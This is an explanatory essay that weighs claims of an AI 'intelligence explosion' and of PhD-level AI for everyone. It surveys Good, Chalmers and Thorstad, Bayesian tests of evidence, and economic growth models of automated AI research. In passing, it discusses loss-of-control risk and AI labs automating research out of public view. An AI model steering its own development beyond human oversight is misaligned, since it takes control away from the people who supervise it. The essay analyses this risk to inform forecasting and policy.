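# Claims of an "intelligence explosion" and of PhD-level reasoning for everyone: what evidence would support them

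## The two claims and what counts as evidence for them

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each round of improvement makes the next come faster, over many rounds. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, and by 2026 senior researchers at the companies that build AI were warning that it might begin soon. The heads of some of the same companies have also promised that AI gives, or will soon give, each person the reasoning power of many people with PhDs. Speeches and headlines tend to conflate the two claims. The explosion claim is about how fast AI improves and whether people still set that pace, while the PhD claim is about what one person with a phone or laptop can work out.

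### Who claimed what

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research could set off "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that would pack years of advances into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Olson (2026) put the claim somewhat more strongly in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, on the news site Axios, writing that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, though he reported later in the article that Chan, Winter and colleagues think one is far from certain.

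Other versions of the claim are broader or give a more exact date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, predicts that decades of development across science and technology will happen in years or months. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named a year in an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

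At least three well-known figures have made the PhD claim, and they did not promise the same thing. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Each genius would be an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or as a team. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) highlighted his forecast that such systems might arrive within one to two years. The definition covers how capable the systems would be and how many would exist,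 but not whether the public would have access to them.

In his letter of July 30, 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta's vision is to bring personal superintelligence to everyone". He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. Superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability, so taken literally, he offered more than PhD-level reasoning. But the uses he listed are more ordinary, and include reaching your goals, making things and being a better friend.

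The wording about PhDs comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the launch of the model GPT-5 in August 2025. On the livestream, PBS reported, he compared it to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". At a press briefing the day before, according to IEEE Spectrum, he spoke of a "team of Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses the phrase "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and a later OpenAI product page compares the model to "a team of experts on call". Altman also said, in remarks quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert. These remarks describe how a conversation feels. Whether the user gets more done or reasons better is a separate question,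 and much harder to measure.

Either claim could be true without the other. If every AI company had stopped developing new models on the day GPT-5 came out, there would have been no chance of an intelligence explosion. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 to all users, so if Altman's description was accurate, each of them would still have had an expert on demand. Conversely, Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that they could automate a large part of AI research without anyone outside noticing. AI could then speed up its own development inside two or three firms while the public still used last year's model.

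The people making these claims combine the two ideas differently. Amodei expects the geniuses but rejects the view that they would transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and cells take time to grow. He also rejects the opposite view, that more intelligence would add very little. Zuckerberg put both ideas into one letter, which he opened by saying that Meta's systems have begun to improve themselves, though the improvement is "slow for now". This is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, in which AI does some of the work that produces better AI, and an explosion would require much more.

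### How companies build and test these systems

GPT-5 is a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large amount of writing. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length in writing, including trial steps and corrections, before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour through further training, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether its attempts succeed. This training works best where a computer can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and programming. Longer reasoning takes more computing time, so OpenAI built GPT-5 to answer easy questions immediately and spend longer on hard ones. It also gave Pro subscribers a version with extended reasoning.

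Training and use are separate stages. During training, a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the output improves. For the biggest models this can take three months or more. The developer then fixes the weights, so conversations don't change them, and every user's question goes through the same model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, puts the computing power needed for training at 100 to 1,000 times what it takes to run a model. That figure is loose, since it depends on how much running one counts, but it implies that the chips that trained one model can afterwards run a great many copies, and both claims rest on this. A company can rent those copies to the public, which the PhD claim needs, or set them to work on the next model, which the explosion claim needs, but the same chip can't do both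 at once.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme that yields one score per model. Some consist of exam questions in physics, biology or mathematics. Others are closer to real work. For RE-Bench, the research organisation METR gave AI research tasks to models and to more than 50 human experts. The models of late 2024 outperformed the experts when the time limit was two hours, but did worse than them when it was eight. Those models are long out of date, but the result still shows that a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and that a claim like "better than the experts" may hold only at some time limits.

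AI research and development, the work a loop would have to speed up, is a series of different jobs. Someone has an idea, such as a new way to filter the text a model learns from, and someone writes the code for it. The company tests the filter on a small model to see whether it helps, which takes computing power it could have used for something else. Ideas that work go into the training run for the next big model. The company then evaluates what that model can do and whether it is safe to release.

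Anthropic reports, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This doesn't mean that new models arrive five times sooner, because having AI write the code doesn't shorten a three-month training run.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a technology is how good it is now. Its rate of progress is how much it improves per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. The table gives invented scores for three fields, on a scale with no upper limit.

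| Field | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 (level) | Gain in the last year (rate) | Yearly change in the gain (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 7 | +2 |

Field A has the best systems but is barely improving. Field B improves fastest, at a constant pace. Field C has by far the worst systems and improves about half as fast as B, but it is the only field whose gains are growing. If all three patterns continued, C would pass A in year 11 and B in year 17, when C would be at 261 and B at 260.

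An explosion would have to look more like C than like A or B, but C might not be one. Its researchers might have had a larger budget every year or hired more people, in which case the acceleration would be real but AI would not have caused it. Evidence for an explosion would have to show an acceleration that would not happen if the researchers had no AI tools.

Much of what people cite as a sign of an explosion concerns the level of ability or its rate of improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse lists games and tasks at which machines have overtaken people, from chess in 1997 to Go in 2016 and poker in 2017, but concedes that the list implies only a gradual overtaking, one ability after another. She also mentions that OpenAI's o3 raised the score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25% within about three months of its predecessor's release. Two scores give a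 rate, but at least three are needed to show that the rate has changed. Percentage scores also stop at 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top of a benchmark, whatever is happening to their underlying ability.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale. If a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years, its yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which looks like acceleration, but it doubles once a year throughout, which is a steady rate. Doublings are the relevant measure for an intelligence explosion, because each round of improvement has to come faster than the last, so the time between doublings must shrink. Chan and colleagues draw a similar contrast between an explosion and the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years. Steady progress in this sense can still be very fast, and it can still transform an economy or put people in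 danger.

### When an observation supports a claim

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that AI systems are increasingly part of the research process at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. Whether it is evidence depends on what one would expect to see if full automation were *not* on the way. An observation supports a claim only so far as it would be less likely if the claim were false. In the language of probability (this is Bayes' rule):

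odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of the observation if the claim is false)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the observation changes nothing, however impressive it looks.

Somebody would almost certainly set a record on a hard benchmark in any given year, whether an intelligence explosion were under way (say, a 99% chance) or AI were merely improving fast at a steady pace (say, 97%). The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.02, so a reader who gave the explosion a 20% chance before the news should give it 20.3% afterwards. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make the record strong evidence for an explosion. The record is strong evidence against a different view, that AI progress has stalled, because a record would be surprising if that view were true.

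Doubling times that kept getting shorter over several generations of models, while the companies' staff and computing power stayed level, could distinguish an explosion from steady progress. Suppose this pattern had a 60% chance of appearing under an explosion and a 5% chance under steady progress. It would then be 12 times as likely under an explosion, and a reader who had given an explosion a 20% chance would raise that to 75%.

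The record score is stronger evidence for the PhD claim than for the intelligence explosion claim, but mainly for the part about the model. A model that reasons like an expert is more likely to top an expert-level benchmark than one that doesn't, so the score is some evidence about the model, but much weaker evidence about the person using it. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks may not lead to productivity in real work, and measuring a person's gain also requires estimating what that person would have managed without the tool.

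Sceptics have to meet the same standard. GPT-6, OpenAI's September 2026 model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete. People who think an explosion is impossible would expect such failures, but so would people who think it is two years away, so the failures do little to decide between the two views. They are stronger evidence against the view that AI can already do all of the research by itself.

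The rule also applies to what people say. A chief executive launching a product would probably praise it highly whether or not it deserved it, so Altman's comparison is weak evidence for the PhD claim. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the same caution about company insiders who predict superintelligence. A change of mind deserves more weight than a view someone has repeated for ten years, because it is less expected. In March 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse could still cite the safety researcher Paul Christiano for the view that AI would most likely speed up AI research gradually. By September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It is less clear how much this change supports the explosion claim, because people could lose control of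 an AI system that had no part in building its successor.

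## What "intelligence explosion" means

The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about memory and meaning, but one paragraph near the start became famous. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
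2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good implied the repetition in the fourth step but did not state it. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Later authors often cut this condition from the quotation, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

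Good doesn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each design would take. He also compares the machine with one person at a time. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and a machine that outthinks any one of them may still do worse than all of them working together.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could challenge each assumption separately. He distinguished three levels: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others,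 whereas Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. All three premises assume that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

The step from AI to AI+ requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve. Copying a human brain into a computer might not qualify, because a more exact copy would be no smarter. Machine learning probably would, since researchers can usually find a better learning algorithm or train for longer.

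The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

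Even the first case isn't an explosion if every generation takes two years, because intelligence then grows like savings at a fixed interest rate, doubling at regular intervals. Chalmers gets faster growth by also assuming that the later machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain. That would make the later steps quicker than the first, but the steps would keep getting quicker only if the machines kept getting faster as well as smarter. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation creates a more intelligent one. Steady compound growth would meet that definition if the rate were high enough.

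In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, framed Good's argument as a question about investment. Cognitive work improves an AI system, and the improved system can do more cognitive work, which goes into the next improvement. The outcome depends on the return on each round of reinvestment. The two series above differ only in that return, yet one grows without limit and the other stalls at 21%. Good's reasoning can't show which series real AI research would follow. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but Yudkowsky considered this an open problem.

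### Objections, and the premises they attack

Good's definition assumes that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, but some researchers deny that intelligence is one quantity even in people. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs an ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. Programming and scientific reasoning might then improve rapidly together while wisdom did not. This version avoids the objection but supports a narrower conclusion, because someone has to show for each ability that the gains carry over.

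The reply doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the explosion idea, points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. He takes this as evidence that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. But the Elo rating is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and nobody has shown which of the two is the better measure of intelligence. Chan and colleagues replace Good's term, intelligence, with "software quality", but they concede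 that they don't know how to weigh a system that does old tasks more cheaply against one that does new tasks.

*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) disputes the picture of a lone mind improving itself, arguing that every earlier intelligence explosion in human history was social and that the next will be too. If that is right, Good's single machine is the wrong image, but the self-improvement loop is still possible, because a society of AI systems could also build a better one.

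In his second step, Good treats designing machines as pure thought. But designing AI also takes experiments, which use chips and time, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the results. The usual reply is that a better designer needs fewer experiments or can learn more from small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power as a constraint mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. They have no direct evidence on waiting times, such as those for long training runs. They mention possible workarounds, including repeatedly improving an already trained model, but don't know how far these can go.

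Thorstad mainly disputes the growth that the loop would have to produce. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he says no one has given good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such growth would be so unusual that it has a low prior probability and needs extraordinary evidence.

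He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't help with this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

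Yet over those same decades chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, because the industry added labour and money fast enough to offset the falling productivity. In Good's loop, better AI would supply the extra effort. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that falling productivity is a claim about what a fixed amount of research yields, which leaves open how much research AI could supply. Economists express the balance as one number, the returns to research (r), and estimates of r for AI are still very uncertain.

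His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Progress can't accelerate endlessly while AI can't do that last tenth, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a year's progress at today's pace into about five weeks. AI might also learn to do the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

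Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly with one example. He wrote that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false. Thorstad accepts that his arguments don't show an explosion to be physically impossible.

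### Five uses of the term

In the weakest sense of the term, an intelligence explosion begins when AI tools make AI researchers faster. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity, often used as a synonym for the explosion, as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". A one-off speed-up would meet that definition. But engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and few people would call that an explosion.

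The term is also used in two other ways, to mean that AI does most AI research or that it does all of it. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. That is well short of most, even though AI was already writing most of the code. The difference between most and all matters because the tasks left to people can slow down the rest. When AI does all the research, human working speed no longer limits progress, though chips and experiments still may.

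The term "self-sustaining acceleration" comes from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whom Chan and colleagues quote. It means that AI is enough to speed up AI progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs (human labor, training compute, etc.)", that is, without more staff or chips from outside the loop. An intelligence explosion proper is this kind of acceleration continued over many rounds.

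In its most extreme use, the term means that capability becomes infinite by a definite date. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later abandoned. In that version, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, so once AI does the research at human level, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times. In a similar model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

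No physical process can reach infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model, fitted to accelerating world population growth, that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A model that reaches infinity no longer describes the world at that point. Growth can still be dramatic before then, as when the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

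Growth can also keep accelerating indefinitely without capability becoming infinite by any fixed date. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, the fourth 3, and so on, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first. Ten doublings then take just under three years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected this middle class of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no infinite endpoint, and that growth to infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Ord stresses the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes at least three months, there can be at most four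 in a year, so there can't be infinitely many by any fixed date, even if each brings a bigger gain than the last.

### What the loop contains

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives another classification, based on which parts of AI production AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms, data and code while the chips stay the same. In the second type, it also improves chip technology. In the third, AI and robots also expand chip production and eventually the whole industrial base behind it, including factories and power plants.

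A company can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. So the software loop could run fastest, but it is also the most likely to stall for lack of chips to run experiments on. An industrial loop could make its own chips, but only as fast as people can mine materials and build plants. Evidence against one type may therefore have little bearing on another. If experiments needed ever more computing power, a software explosion might be impossible while an industrial one remained possible over a longer period.

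*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, treats a technological explosion and an industrial explosion as separate topics. They involve rapid progress in science and in production generally, which better AI could cause without AI itself improving any faster.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on the software type. Their definition requires years of advances in months or less, so it sets a minimum size for the change, which Good's doesn't. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software explosion but don't require growth to infinity. In a note, they admit that an explosion is hard to define precisely enough to measure, and they leave this to future research. They would have companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, to help detect the start of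 an explosion.

They expect full automation to matter because it could add so many researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. That may be optimistic, because the models in that test fell short of the human experts over eight hours, and matching them might take many more tokens. Using all this capacity for research would also leave OpenAI with none for its customers.

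According to the paper, productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", although the authors think newer systems are probably getting close. Less than eight weeks earlier, the Axios article had reported that leading AI developers believed their technology had arrived at the singularity. Both statements could be true. AI tools could already be speeding up AI research, which is enough to fit the Axios description, without the acceleration being able to sustain itself.

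### Four test cases

Imagine four AI companies. At the first, researchers start using AI tools, and the time it takes capability to double falls from 12 months to 6 and stays there. At the second, AI takes over all of the research, but capability still doubles every 12 months because experiments have to wait for chips. At the third, an AI tool discovers a training method that brings three years' worth of progress in a month, and then the old pace returns. At the fourth, people do all the research without AI tools, and the doubling time falls from 12 months to 10 and then to 8 because investors keep paying for more chips.

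| Company | One-off speed-up from AI | AI does most research | AI does all research | Self-sustaining acceleration | Infinite capability by a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at twice its old pace | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Full automation, slow progress | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Single large jump | Yes, for a month | No | No | No | No |
| Growth bought with computing power | No | No | No | No | No |

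None of the four is having an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. The company with full automation shows that handing all research to AI doesn't guarantee faster progress. The single jump fits Chan and colleagues' short definition, since AI packed years of advances into a month, but it doesn't meet their further requirement that the acceleration sustain itself.

The company that buys more chips is the hardest case to distinguish from a real explosion, because its doubling times shrink as they would in an explosion. An outsider would also need to know where the chips came from. If AI had designed them and robots had built them, the extra computing power would be part of an industrial loop, and the acceleration could count. The case is less clear if the company had paid ordinary factories for the chips with money earned by selling its AI. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, those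 chips are still an outside input, so the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining, even though the company couldn't have afforded them without its AI.

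## When AI improving AI would keep speeding up

AI improving AI keeps speeding up only if the research effort that better AI adds more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists compare the two using Charles Jones's 1995 model of research-driven growth, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI.

### The growth model

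In the model, A stands for software efficiency, which grows over time. When A doubles, a company can train an AI system of the same ability with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that simple measure, A multiplied by about 2.5 each year.

The growth rate of A, meaning its percentage rise per year, depends on research effort and on how far the software has already come:

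growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here E is research effort and k is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ captures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

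While people do the research, E grows only when companies hire more of them or buy them more equipment. For progress to stay steady, the growth in E^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. That ratio is r, the returns to research. (If effort grows at a steady rate, the total effort so far grows at the same rate, so either can serve as the measure.)

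If AI does all the research while the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, assuming the gain applies to running models as well as training them. E then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

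Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases, both with λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| 3rd | 3 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 2.1 months | 48 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 96 months |
| First ten together | 19.8 months | 511 years |

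If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 20 months in total. If β is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the software still improves every year, but a thousandfold gain takes five centuries.

In the model, the 20th doubling takes about six hours and the 30th about eleven minutes, far too short a time to train an AI system and test whether it is better. The formula stops describing real research well before doublings get that short, so the 20 months are not a forecast of infinitely efficient software. An r above 1 means that progress would speed up for now and keep speeding up for as long as r stayed above 1.

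There are good reasons to expect r to fall. Training a model always takes some minimum amount of computation, so A has a ceiling. Some parts of the software have lower ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already use half of what the chip can do, they can become at most twice as fast. AI will probably also be better at improving some parts than others, and the rest will then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

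### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady growth has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In the model's terms, this means β is above zero. The loop slows down only if β is above λ, a much stronger condition, though critics such as Thorstad count the finding as evidence against an explosion.

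Computer chips show how much the two conditions can differ. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which means that effort rose roughly eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5 for chips. This figure doesn't apply to AI software, which needs its own estimate.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, supports a weaker conclusion, which Whitfill and Wu summarise in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): an r above 1 is possible, but the evidence is imperfect and varies by context. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis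 by Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from historical data, then adjusted for limited computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They conclude that progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after AI took over the research, at least at first. That percentage follows almost directly from the range they chose. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1, where progress accelerates. With a lower bound of 0.2, the same method would have given 44%.

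Some of these papers share estimates or authors, so they confirm one another less than the same number of independent papers would. The paper by Eth and Davidson and the one by Davidson and Houlden both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, and Ho worked on two of the analyses above.

The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize". On a steady path, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 2.5-fold and threefold a year for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and of tenfold a year for all methods together. If research effort tripled every year, these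 figures would give an r of 0.8, 1 and 2.1. Effort is also hard to measure, because a company's staff list leaves out the academics whose published ideas it uses, and a count of published papers leaves out whatever companies keep secret.

### How far and how fast

Knowing r exactly would establish only whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden also considered how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over and how much room for improvement is left. They simulated a company that gets no new chips and replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast. In the simulation, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. To avoid an infinite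 result, they lowered r by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubled, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a completely new approach to AI or implausibly large efficiency gains.

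Most of the first row comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so three years of overall progress correspond to six years of software progress. At eight times the old speed, that takes nine months, even if progress never accelerates further. By the same arithmetic, ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years, so fitting them into one year requires either a much larger jump or a loop that keeps speeding up. A reader who thinks r is slightly below 1 could therefore accept something close to the 60% and reject the 20%.

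The least certain input is the room left for improvement. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and acknowledges a fair amount of guesswork about gains beyond that. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said he had interviewed people about how much further efficiency might improve and had asked others to review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

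### Can researchers replace chips?

The discussion so far has treated research effort as a single quantity, but it combines thinking, which AI can supply, with experiments, which need chips. A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before might progress much faster, or most of those researchers might be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Economists express the answer as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more thought can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding one helps little without adding the other.

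Whitfill and Wu derived what each case implies for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only part of the extra thinking turns into research effort. When thinking contributes half of the total, for example, λ/β has to exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden assume this middle case, and their estimates of r already include the reduction. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

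A cap can still be high. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, which makes thinking and compute mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold, enough to fit a year of progress into less than two weeks. But with σ near zero, the extra researchers would achieve almost nothing.

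To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response, and got σ = 2.58. On this evidence, AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

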